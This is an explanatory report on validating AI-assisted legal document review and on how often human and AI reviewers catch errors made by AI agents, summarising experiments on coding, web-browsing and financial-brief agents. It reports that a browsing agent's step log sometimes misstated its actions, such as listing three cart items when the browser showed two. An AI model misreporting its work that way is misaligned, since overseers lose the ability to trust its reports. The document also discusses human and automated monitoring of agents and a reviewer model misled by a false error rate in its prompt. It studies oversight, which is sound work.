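Sampling every group isn't enough if the people judging the sample know what the tool decided. Someone who is told that every document in a pile is probably irrelevant will tend to agree. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* that a recall estimate is valid only if the judgments behind it are independent of the review. In lawsuits, the same decisions are often used to train the software, to determine when to stop the review and then to test the result.

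To check a tool like aiR blind, a program could draw random documents from the selected pile, the discarded pile and the files that the search strings excluded. It would shuffle them together and remove the tool's decisions and rationales. An expert who took no part in the review would then judge each document. Finally, the program would sort the documents back into their original groups, use the expert's judgments to estimate the number of relevant documents in each group, and add up the estimates.

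As in the refund company's audits, a reviewer who overlooks errors makes the results look better than they are. In the first example, if true elusion is 2 percent and the reviewer recognizes only half of the relevant documents in the discard pile, the company will report 90 percent recall instead of 82. LinkedIn told the plaintiffs that people checked samples from each category, but it did not disclose how large the samples were or whether the reviewers could see aiR's decisions.

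### Who gets to see the error rate

Under Beeler's order, the plaintiffs can't obtain LinkedIn's estimate of elusion without first showing that something specific is missing. They can't calculate elusion themselves, because only LinkedIn has the discarded documents. They can look for indirect evidence that documents are missing, such as an email that mentions an absent attachment, a gap of several months in one manager's messages, or a document that a third party produced and LinkedIn did not. They can't calculate an error rate from such evidence.

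One reason for the rule is that cases could turn into expensive arguments about samples if every litigant could audit the other's search. Another is that the side that holds the data usually knows best how to search it. A recall figure can also lead to a dispute, since 82 percent sounds poor to an opponent even if no affordable method would have done better. The figure is still just as useful to the side that must rely on the result.

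Plaintiffs have done better when they raised the issue while the court was setting the rules for the review. In 2024, in litigation over sexual assaults on Uber passengers, a court in the same district required samples from all three groups of documents and disclosure of recall, though it set no minimum recall. In a 2025 New Jersey case about insulin prices, the judge rejected a defendant's plan to sample only the discard pile because it could produce "opaque and potentially unreliable recall calculations". Both courts followed a protocol that Grossman wrote in 2018 as a court-appointed expert in a case about chicken prices.

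The parties can also agree on disclosure themselves. A week before the LinkedIn order, the parties in James v. Cerebras Systems, another case in that district, agreed on separate rules for generative AI. Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) reports that they promised to disclose their prompts, error rates, elusion and numbers of reviewers, almost exactly what the LinkedIn plaintiffs failed to get. If one side filtered documents with search terms before the AI review, the other could sample the documents removed. The LinkedIn parties had negotiated their rules in 2023 and never tried to amend them.

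The refund company would be in the plaintiffs' position if it hired a contractor to run its agent. The contractor would hold the logs and might refuse to share the error rate once a dispute began. The contract should therefore specify, before work starts, how to draw the samples, who judges them and who sees the results.

### Does it matter how the tool decides?

At the 2026 Legalweek conference, a few months before the LinkedIn order, lawyers argued a mock case about aiR in front of Peck, who ruled that validation statistics were enough to justify the review. Cameron, in *Legalweek's GenAI mock courtroom may be the warning nobody heeded*, objects that recall and precision measure only whether documents were sorted correctly, not whether the tool's reasoning was sound or whether the same prompt would give the same result an hour later. Grossman told the same publication that lawyers had started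 using generative tools without first doing the kind of independent testing that researchers had done on the older software.

Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) takes the opposite view, describing generative AI as another predictive engine in a familiar process in which lawyers define what they want, apply the tool and validate the results. On this view, a court no more needs to know how a language model reached its decisions than how the older software calculated its scores.

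The reply is mostly right about repeatability. LinkedIn hands over the result of one completed review, and a sample of that result measures its recall even if a second review would have gone differently. But the estimate covers only that review. If the parties agree on broader search strings, aiR will have to judge new documents that the old samples don't include. A rewritten prompt also needs a fresh sample, especially if the lawyers rewrote it to fix errors they found in the old sample.

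Two runs with equal recall can also differ in ways that matter to the parties. Suppose each run finds 90 percent of 8,900 relevant documents and their misses are unrelated. About 1,600 documents would then appear in one production but not the other. The difference would probably be smaller in practice, since real runs tend to miss the same documents, but a plaintiff whose case depends on one email could still win or lose because of which run the defendant used.

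The objection about reasoning is strongest where lawyers rely on more than the sorting. If they use the tool's rationale to withhold a document as confidential legal advice, or its summaries to choose which witnesses to question, recall is no evidence that those rationales or summaries are right. Even for sorting, the reasons behind the errors matter. A tool that finds 90 percent of the relevant documents might have missed the rest at random, or it might have misinterpreted a project's code name and discarded every email about the one deal at issue, and its recall would be the same in both cases. In a 2023 case between the insurer BCBSM and the pharmacy chain Walgreen, the court's validation worksheet therefore covered how important the missed documents were as well as how many there were. To judge their importance, a lawyer has to read the relevant documents found in the sample of the discard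 pile and look for what they have in common.

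## What human reviewers catch: experiments with agents that make hidden mistakes

The lawyer who reads that sample and the accountant who audits the refund company's July cases will both miss some errors. The hardest to find are silent defects, which trigger no warning and pass the automatic tests, so only closer inspection can reveal them. Researchers plant silent defects and count how many the reviewers find.

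### Thirty-six people and a coding agent

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave six short programming tasks to each of 36 people who knew some Python. A coding agent wrote the code. The participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They had to get the code through automatic checks before submitting it, and the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions.

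The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others, it contained a silent defect, which the checks did not catch. In the remaining two, it failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem.

One task resembled the refund company's work. The program had to calculate each member's total by adding approved charges, subtracting refunds and ignoring cancellations. The agent's version ignored refunds too. If a member paid $60 and got $60 back, the total should be zero, but the program calculated $60. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal the mistake, but rerunning the supplied example or testing a canceled charge might not.

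Of the 12 people who received this billing defect, 9 fixed it, the best result for any task. The worst result was 1 of 12, on a scheduling task in which the agent's code merged back-to-back classes into one.

Overall, participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 percent. After each task, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect (79 percent), they chose 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they fixed it, so a manager would learn little by asking reviewers whether they are sure.

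Successful reviews lasted 10.8 minutes on average and unsuccessful ones 5.8. Reviewers who notice a problem need extra time to fix it, so this difference doesn't prove that slower reviewing finds more errors. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced ones 57 percent. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who seldom did.

### Where the reviews broke down

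Few participants simply trusted the checks. In most tasks they did some further checking, but much of it could not have exposed the defect.

| How far the review got | Tasks with a silent defect (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Some checking beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| A check aimed at a specific requirement | 40 |
| Evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| The participant recognized the defect | 30 |
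| The participant fixed it | 26 |

Two more participants fixed a defect without a targeted check, one of them by reading the code. In the largest group of failures, 23 tasks, participants made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In five tasks, participants had output that revealed the defect but didn't realize what it meant.

After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had done. They fixed 28 percent of silent defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second. They checked about as often as before but recognized more of the defects, and their confidence hardly changed. The feedback may have helped them improve, but practice may have helped too.

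A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50 percent) that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9 percent) when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, and some tasks were much harder than others, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Across the whole study, people did about equally well on silent defects before and after a visible failure.

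The 39 percent is not a general catch rate either, because it depends on which defects the researchers planted. The participants, aged 19 to 35, were working on short exercises where mistakes had no consequences, and one said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort. On the other hand, two thirds of the tasks contained a defect, which gave participants much more reason to be suspicious than someone reviewing a refund agent that is right 99 percent of the time.

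### Errors that the step-by-step record hid

Many agents show a record of their steps, which might make errors easier to find. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser and lists its plan and each action, with screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

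In the first study, participants used the agent for several tasks at once. One was to calculate how much a family would save on four aquarium visits by buying annual passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the child's ticket price and used an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none reached the right answer.

The agent's log was sometimes false. One participant ordered a pizza with side dishes and read in the log that the agent had put three items in the cart, but the browser showed two. The log also didn't show when the agent had failed to do something it should have done. For example, when the agent searched a website for tuna appetizers, it usually failed to scroll down to the recipes in the appetizer section.

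The second study tested three shorter summaries. Participants recognized 39 percent of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 percent with a written explanation linked to screenshots, and 65 percent with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain part of the difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable, but a sensible plan is weak evidence of a correct answer if the agent may have made a mistake in carrying out one step.

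In the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full record, so that clicking a requirement opened the relevant screenshot or text. Twelve new people each judged eight answers, half of which were wrong. They used the old display for four answers and the new one for the other four.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
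| Average confidence when they missed an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The gain in accuracy is only two more correct judgments out of 48. The paper's averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so both extra correct judgments came from accepting right answers they would otherwise have rejected.

The links saved time because people no longer had to search a long record for the evidence. But the researchers had filled in the checklist from the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green check mark, which may be why people felt surer of wrong answers. Participants also tended to check what was easy, such as the arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere. Since they could use the web, many repeated the task themselves, which may have made the results for the two displays more similar. The study also had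 so few participants that it could have missed a moderate improvement.

The refund company could easily build the same flaw into its review screen. A check mark next to "goods returned" should come from the warehouse's records, never from the agent's summary.

### Automation bias and rare errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes two related problems. Anchoring means people who see the AI's answer before forming their own are more likely to agree with it. Complacency means people watch a system less closely because it usually works.

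In the 2026 study *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, five employees reviewed 120 AI-generated advertisements with the help of AI judges that flagged possible problems. The employees accepted 75 percent of the judges' findings about how the product looked. When people labeled the ads without seeing those findings, their labels supported only 46 percent of the findings. Some of the difference may come from real problems that people overlook without help. But one reviewer marked far fewer scenes than a colleague when the findings were hidden, and nearly as many as the others when they were visible.

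Complacency is hard to avoid when errors are rare. If 1 percent of refund cases are wrong, a reviewer who approves everything unread is right 99 percent of the time. A careful reviewer who spends five minutes on each case comes across an average of one error about every eight hours, and so gets little practice at recognizing them.

The largest experiment on this comes from Anthropic, which has a product to promote. According to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent, which asked permission before running commands. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but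 not on what. They also worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual.

### What approval rates can show

Records of real use show how often people accept an AI's proposals, but seldom whether they should have.

| Who decides | What they decide on | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code users | Single commands | 97% |
| Claude Code users | Plans | 61% |
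| Reviewers of AI-made ads | An AI judge's findings about the product | 75% |
| US judges | A risk score's recommendation | 70% |

Anthropic suggests that many users approve commands by reflex. The 97 percent approval rate alone can't establish that, because users who judged every command correctly would also approve 97 percent if exactly 3 percent were harmful. The experiment with the planted command is better evidence because the right answer was known.

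A low approval rate doesn't prove that people review well, either. The figure for judges comes from *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts. It also cites a study in which some judges made better decisions than the algorithm, so overriding it can be right. But people also reject good advice. Gies Business (2026), the University of Illinois business school, describes experiments in which auditors who felt their AI skills were inadequate discounted high-quality AI-based advice.

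### Developers and a scientist at work

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers, 12 of them at Microsoft. The developers set limits before the agent started, worked out a plan with it and reviewed the result. They seldom watched it work, probably because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly.

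Many of the developers interviewed used shortcuts when reviewing. They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, or passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. The same two signals misled people in the experiments. The developers also found the agent's code harder to review than their own, and they had to reread it after each correction because the agent might have changed something else. Their effort depended on the stakes. One read every line of code that would go into a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Interviews can't show how many errors either approach missed.

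In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), physicists Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues had one scientist direct a team of AI agents at a large X-ray facility in New York. The agents ran the instrument, analyzed the images and chose where to measure next, in three sessions totaling more than 50 active hours. Afterwards, a language model used the complete transcripts to trace who had introduced, caught and fixed each error.

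Between 59 and 68 percent of corrections involved more than one participant. The scientist wrote less than 1 percent of the text, but in two of the three sessions caught about as many of the others' errors as the lead agent did. In one case, the scientist had asked for measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart. The setting was correct, as the lead agent confirmed, but the scientist saw on a plot of the results that the points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid, so the setting had had no effect. Another agent then found and fixed the fault in the code.

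The agents caught the scientist's mistakes too, including a wrong data folder and a value off by a factor of ten. They tended to find problems in code and logs, while the scientist noticed results that made no physical sense. These findings come from a single scientist at one instrument. The transcripts contain only errors that somebody caught, so they can't show what share went unnoticed.

### Accountants, claims handlers and lawyers

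There is little comparable research on business professionals. Most existing studies measure their opinions or productivity, and it is hard to find published data on how often accountants, claims handlers or lawyers catch an agent's errors.

The closest evidence on accountants comes from a study by Choi and Xie, which Murray (2025) summarizes in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the "Boring" Stuff*. The study combined a survey of 277 accountants with records from 79 small and medium-sized firms. Senior accountants stepped in when the software reported low confidence. Junior staff were more likely to accept its output even when the software flagged it as uncertain. Sending doubtful cases to a person therefore helps only if that person knows what to do with them. In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters propose two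 experiments with auditors, but there are no results yet.

The evidence from insurance is mainly complaints. TechSpot reports that 98 percent of the reviews in which claims adjusters mentioned AI on the employment site Glassdoor were negative, often because the adjusters had to fix the AI's mistakes. These reviews don't show how many mistakes the adjusters missed.

Lawyers' failures are better documented, though only as individual incidents. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes one in which neither the lawyer who filed invented precedents nor the trial court noticed they were fake, and the court relied on them in its order. A lawyer can easily catch an invented case by looking it up, but has to read a real one to notice that it doesn't support the point the AI cites it for. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described this second kind of error.

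Without measurements, planners have to guess how many errors reviewers will correct. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of the US food aid program, assumes that reviewers correct 80 percent of the real errors that an AI flags. If people review only flagged cases, the number of jurisdictions that reach the target error rate rises from 17 when reviewers correct 60 percent of those errors to 21 when they correct all of them.

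### Measuring a reviewer with planted errors

The refund company doesn't have to guess, because it can plant errors of its own. Suppose it hides 50 wrong cases among those a reviewer sees in July, and the reviewer catches 20. The estimated catch rate is 40 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 26 to 55 percent. If the reviewer also finds 24 genuine errors, there were probably about

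24 / 0.40 = 60

of them, and 36 escaped.

This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as the genuine ones. In the coding study, 75 percent of people fixed the billing defect, but only 8 percent fixed the scheduling defect. If the planted errors resemble the billing defect and the genuine ones resemble the scheduling defect, a reviewer who finds 24 genuine errors would appear to have missed 8 but would really have missed about 276. The company should therefore copy mistakes that its agent has actually made and keep a separate catch rate for each kind. It should also include errors it learned of only through customer complaints, because otherwise it will plant only the kinds that its reviewers already know how to find.

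Planted cases must also never lead to a payment, so the software has to restore the correct version after the review. Reviewers who expect planted cases may be more careful than usual, which helps if the company plants errors all year but makes reviewers look better than they are in a one-week test.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses a planted error could take a break, change tasks or be retrained. They also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers may use the data to judge performance. A reviewer under that pressure could start rejecting anything unusual, so the company should also count false alarms. The published experiments don't establish whether planting errors makes people better reviewers over the long term.

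### Other ways to catch more

Reviewers can avoid anchoring by working out their own answer before they see the agent's. This is also the surest way to find omissions. If a legal brief leaves out a controlling precedent, nothing in the text shows that it is missing, and *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that the only way to find it is to redo the research. Similarly, a refund for one returned chair looks complete unless the reviewer sees from the warehouse's records that the customer sent back two. The drawback is that the reviewer repeats the work that the agent was supposed to save. Mitchell and colleagues also note early evidence that users dislike systems designed to make them rely less on AI. Direct tests of this method on agents' work are scarce.

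The evidence for targeted tests is stronger. In the coding study, participants who checked a specific requirement fixed the silent defect in 26 of 40 tasks, while those who didn't fixed it in 2 of 31. The researchers didn't assign people to use such tests, and better programmers may have been more likely to think of them. Still, the company can tell reviewers in advance what to test. Asking them "What would this refund be if the customer had returned everything?" is more useful than asking them to confirm that the case looks right.

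The company can also ask for fewer approvals. Anthropic's users rejected 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of single commands, which suggests that people think harder about a few large decisions than about many small ones. The comparison is loose, since users may reject a plan because they want something else, not because they found a mistake. Approving a plan also doesn't check whether the agent carries it out correctly.

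### A formality, or a different kind of check?

Some evidence suggests that human review at scale is largely a formality. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites Anthropic's reporting that its automatic monitors flag roughly 100,000 agent transcripts a week and that people read about 50 of them. In the experiment with the dangerous command, Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands. The testers refused only 6 of the commands it had let through, so requiring approval from both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

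Other studies found that human reviewers contribute something AI reviewers don't. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), panels of three human reviewers raised 11.5 distinct issues per scientific paper, while panels of three AI reviewers raised 3.1 because they kept making the same points. In the advertising study, the employees themselves found most of the problems with the scripts. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers, and the seven that every AI system missed were all omissions. That study had no human reviewers, so it doesn't show whether people would have found them.

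The people in the two groups of studies had very different tasks. The testers had to click yes or no on one command after another. The peer reviewers and the X-ray scientist knew the subject, had the original material and were looking for anything that seemed wrong. A refund reviewer who approves 10,000 summaries is working like the testers, while one who investigates 100 invoices using the original documents is working much more like the peer reviewers and the scientist.

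Reviewers need practice at a task to keep catching an agent's mistakes. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get for the moments when they have to step in. If the agent handles every refund, new employees may never learn what a normal one looks like. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend that reviewers regularly do the task themselves without AI.

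## An AI reviewer checking financial briefs: how much checking pays

A reviewer who spends longer on a case is more likely to find an error in it, but at some point another minute of review costs more than it saves. The refund company faces this trade-off whether its reviewer is a person or a second model. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) works out where that point is and tests parts of the answer on an AI reviewer.

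### When another minute stops paying

The calculation puts every cost in minutes of work.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *q* | Share of the agent's drafts that contain an error | 10% |
| *κ* | Average time to find an error that is there | 5 minutes |
| *R* | Time to repair an error the reviewer finds | 10 minutes |
| *c* | Later cost of an error that escapes | 600 minutes |

If a draft contains an error, the chance that the reviewer still hasn't found it after *V* minutes is e^(−*V*/*κ*). In the example, 37 percent of errors remain after 5 minutes and 14 percent after 10. The expected cost per draft is

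*V* + *qR*(1 − e^(−*V*/*κ*)) + *qc* e^(−*V*/*κ*),

which adds up the checking time, the repairs and the cost of the errors that escape.

Finding an error saves *c* − *R*, or 590 minutes. At the start, the reviewer finds errors at a rate of *q*/*κ* per minute, so a minute of checking saves *q*(*c* − *R*)/*κ* minutes later. Checking pays only if this is more than 1, which gives a threshold of

*q*₀ = *κ*/(*c* − *R*) = 5/590 = 0.85%.

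If the agent's error rate is lower than that, the company should use its drafts unchecked. If the rate is higher, checking pays at first, but each further minute finds fewer errors because the reviewer has already found many of them. The reviewer should stop when another minute saves exactly one minute, which happens at

*V* = *κ* ln(*q*/*q*₀).

For an error rate of 10 percent, this is 5 × ln(11.8), or about 12 minutes.

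The threshold varies widely with the harm an escaped error does. Suppose a wrong 20-dollar refund takes 20 minutes to fix after the customer complains, but 10 if a reviewer catches it. The threshold is then 5/10, so checking is worthwhile only if the agent gets more than half of these refunds wrong. (This ignores customers who are underpaid and never complain.) If the company loses a 50,000-dollar payment and values an hour of work at 50 dollars, the loss equals 60,000 minutes of work and the threshold is about 1 in 12,000. At an error rate of 1 percent, each such invoice warrants 24 minutes of checking.

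### A better agent first saves time

With the original costs, the formula gives these results for 10,000 cases:

| Agent's error rate | Best checking time per case | Total checking time | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 2,972 hours | 85 |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 2,057 hours | 85 |
| 3% | 6.3 minutes | 1,053 hours | 85 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 138 hours | 85 |
| 0.5% | none | none | 50 |

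An agent with a 1 percent error rate lets as many errors escape review as one with a 30 percent error rate. The reviewer always stops when the remaining chance of an error has fallen to 0.85 percent, so a better agent only shortens the review. The number of escaped errors starts to fall once the agent is good enough that its work needs no checking.

The company can reduce escapes before then by making errors easier to find. Suppose a new review screen shows the warehouse's record next to each refund and cuts the average search from 5 minutes to 1. At a 10 percent error rate, the best checking time falls from 12.3 minutes to 4.1, and escapes fall from 85 to 17. At a 1 percent error rate, the best checking time rises from 0.8 minutes to 1.8 because more checking is now worth doing.

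Checking also limits how much time an agent can save. Lijo applies this to GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, where experts needed 404 minutes for an average task and 109 to review a finished one. If an expert reviews every draft, GPT-5 can make the work at most 3.6 times as fast, even if it never makes a mistake. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, concludes that full review is practical for work like extracting fields from documents, where checking takes much less time than producing, but not where checking takes nearly as long as deciding.

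### Trusting the agent too much

The best checking time depends on the error rate the reviewer expects from the agent. Suppose the true error rate is 10 percent and the reviewer thinks it is 1 percent. The reviewer spends 0.8 minutes on each draft instead of 12.3, and 8.5 percent of drafts go out with an error instead of 0.85 percent. Including the time lost to escaped errors, each draft takes 33.5 minutes more than it would with the right belief, although timing only the review would show a large improvement.

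In general, if the reviewer underestimates the error rate by a factor of *m* and still does some checking, the loss is

*κ*(*m* − 1 − ln *m*).

Overestimating the error rate tenfold (*m* = 0.1) adds only 7 minutes per draft, so a company that is unsure of its agent's error rate should assume a high one.

An experiment with management consultants shows a similar pattern in people. The researchers deliberately chose a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5 percent of the time. Those who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60 percent of the time. Lijo divides the 11.5 minutes saved per task by the 0.245 extra errors per task and concludes that GPT-4 was worth using on this task only if correcting a wrong answer took less than 47 minutes. The consultants may have trusted the model too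 much, or they may have checked little because a mistake in an experiment has no consequences, and the published data fit both explanations.

### When the assumptions fail

The formulas assume that a draft has at most one error that matters, that repairs are always correct, and that the reviewer never raises a false alarm. They also assume that the reviewer minimizes the total time lost, including other people's time. A reviewer whom the company judges on speed may act as if an escaped error wasted 60 minutes instead of 600. The threshold is then 10 percent, so that reviewer has no reason to check the example agent's drafts.

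Another assumption is that the reviewer finds errors at a constant rate. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) describes a different pattern, in which early checks catch the obvious errors and deeper checks require recalculating the result or consulting an expert. When Lijo tried other search patterns, the simple formula for checking time no longer held, and the number of errors that escaped changed with the quality of the agent. Reviewers who trusted the agent too much were still never slower or more accurate than well-informed ones, and Lijo proved that this is true for any search pattern if the other assumptions hold.

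The model also assumes that the reviewer reads for the full planned time. If the reviewer instead stops at the first error, escapes are 0.60 percent when the agent's error rate is 30 percent and 0.84 percent when it is 2 percent, so slightly more errors get through when the agent is better. Another assumption is that a long enough search finds every error, but the reviewer will miss errors it doesn't know how to recognize, no matter how long it searches.

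### An AI reviewer with priced lookups

Lijo tested some of these predictions on short financial briefs. Each brief gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies for the quarter ended June 30, 2026. The figures came from official filings published after the models' training data were collected, so the models couldn't have memorized them. Some briefs were correct, and the others each contained one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong period or two swapped digits.

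The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, had one tool, which showed one line of one company's accounts per lookup. Nine lookups covered everything. The prompt counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each escaped error as 600 minutes, so a full check took 27 minutes and was worthwhile if the error rate was above 4.5 percent (27/600).

In the first test, Lijo fixed the number of lookups and used 25 faulty briefs for each setting.

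| Lookups | Errors caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 100% |

The first lookup helped the most because the reviewer was good at picking a suspicious line. It found the error about twice as often as a random lookup would have. Each extra lookup after that added 8 or 9 points, so the gains did not keep shrinking, contrary to the model's assumption. With only nine lines to check, a full check left no errors. Many refund cases also have few items to check, such as an amount, an account and a few dates.

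In the second test, the reviewer could choose how much to check, and the prompt gave the true error rate. The reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but 96 percent of the reviews used either no lookups or all nine. At a 2 percent error rate, three quarters of the reviews checked nothing. At 5 percent, about half checked everything, and at 10 percent and above, all of them did. The reviewer compared the cost of checking everything with the cost of checking nothing, and wrote out the calculation in many reviews. Lijo estimates that a single lookup would have been slightly cheaper than either option at the two lowest error rates.

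For the third test, Lijo used 40 briefs, 12 of which had an error, and told the reviewer that the error rate was 3 percent instead of the true 30 percent. The reviewer had caught all 12 errors when given the true rate, but with the false one it made no lookups in 29 of the 40 reviews and let 9 wrong figures through, in 22.5 percent of the briefs. By the prompt's time estimates, the reviewer saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief and caused 135 minutes of later work.

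A warning in the prompt to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer described the 3 percent figure as unverified and then checked nothing, and 7 errors escaped. Across all three versions of the test, the reviewer corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed it, so all 16 errors that escaped were in reviews that never opened such a line.

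The test used one model that was following prices in its prompt, so it doesn't show how people would behave. Skipping the check was the right response to the information given, since 3 percent is below the prompt's break-even rate. If a company configures its AI reviewer this way, one outdated number in the prompt can make the reviewer skip most checks.

The safer design is to have ordinary software require a lookup for every figure. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, where they planted errors in scientific papers. Claude Code could download cited papers but never did, and it caught 26.7 percent of the citation errors in astrophysics papers. The researchers' own system, Skepthical, always retrieves cited papers and caught 46.7 percent, though it also uses models from three companies, which may explain part of the difference.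 On machine learning papers, which the models seemed to know better, compulsory retrieval gave no advantage.

Lijo also wanted to see how the reviewer handled errors that a drafting agent makes by itself, but Claude Haiku 5.5 made none in 140 briefs. When the prompt didn't mention the drafter's record, the reviewer checked every line of 20 of these briefs and found nothing to correct. Drafting with Haiku and reviewing with Sonnet cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the brief alone and took 3.2 times as long. A clean sample of 140 is enough to put the error rate below the 4.5 percent threshold, so at these prices the company could have skipped the review. All the errors in the study were therefore artificial. Models often share errors, so a drafter and a reviewer from the same developer might misread a filing in the same way, and this experiment couldn't have detected that.

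### One hundred planted errors and thousands of comments

Most documents don't have a short list of lines to look up. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, which are closer to a long contract or an audit report, and gave the papers to several general models and two commercial review tools.

| Reviewer | Planted errors caught | Comments made |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 |
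| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52 | 227 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 |
| Reviewer3, a commercial tool | 30 | 125 |

Together, the systems caught 93 errors. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, but different models caught different ones. Here only one model has to catch an error, whereas a vote needs a majority. All the systems missed the same seven omissions. In one of these, Litvak had deleted a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system flagged that there might be unreported measures.

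Litvak did not measure false alarms. The best reviewer made about 440 comments that didn't match a planted error. Some may identify real flaws in the original papers, and others may be wrong. At five minutes each, a person would need about 37 hours to assess these comments for ten papers. The systems that caught more errors generally made more comments too, so the ranking doesn't show whether the best ones were better at spotting errors or just commented more. Pooling the comments from all the systems leaves 3,641 to sort through, though many are probably duplicates.

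A reviewer that flags everything will catch every error, and some models come close to flagging everything. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) tested models on 43 correct sets of company accounts and 62 with one altered figure. In nine of 14 complete tests, the model flagged at least 95 percent of the correct accounts. GPT-5.5 flagged all of them. These false alarms usually occurred because the accounts left out some minor items. For instance, GPT-4.1 added Cisco's cash, unpaid customer bills and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and reported an error because total current assets were $35 billion. The simplified accounts didn't list the items that made up the difference.

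Panda warns that the checklist in the prompt encouraged this mistake, so a better prompt might prevent many of the false alarms. Only Claude Sonnet 4 caught all 62 errors without flagging any correct accounts, partly because some altered figures had decimals that stood out among whole numbers. After Panda rounded those figures, the model caught 79 percent of the errors.

False alarms were much less common in the study by Zubeldia and colleagues, who also had the reviewers read unaltered copies of their 30 papers. The best systems caught 71 percent of the planted errors in astrophysics and 81 percent in machine learning. For most systems, a panel of models judged fewer than 10 percent of the comments on the unaltered copies to be clearly false. Comments on mathematics were false much more often, at 30 percent in astrophysics and 67 percent in machine learning. The low rate for most systems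 suggests that many of the extra comments in Litvak's test were reasonable, but the two studies used different papers, prompts and standards.

The planted errors can also be faulty. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), the best reviewer caught 71.6 percent of them. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues examined 40 of their planted errors by hand and judged 33 genuine, five ambiguous and two not errors. Litvak only spot-checked the 100 errors, so some of the reviewers' misses may have been correct judgments. The refund company can avoid both problems by testing its AI reviewer on real cases that a careful person has already settled, including plenty of correct ones, and counting misses and false alarms separately.

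### Equal accuracy, different review loads

The calculations so far assumed that every draft was equally likely to be wrong. If the agent's confidence separates risky cases from safe ones, the company can save a great deal of checking. In the earlier example, 2,000 low-confidence cases had an error rate of 10 percent and 8,000 high-confidence cases had a rate of 1 percent. With the original costs, Lijo's formula gives 12.3 minutes of checking for each risky case and 0.8 for each safe one, or 522 hours in all. A company that couldn't tell the two groups apart would apply the average error rate of 2.8 percent to every case and spend 996 hours. Either way, 85 errors would go undetected.

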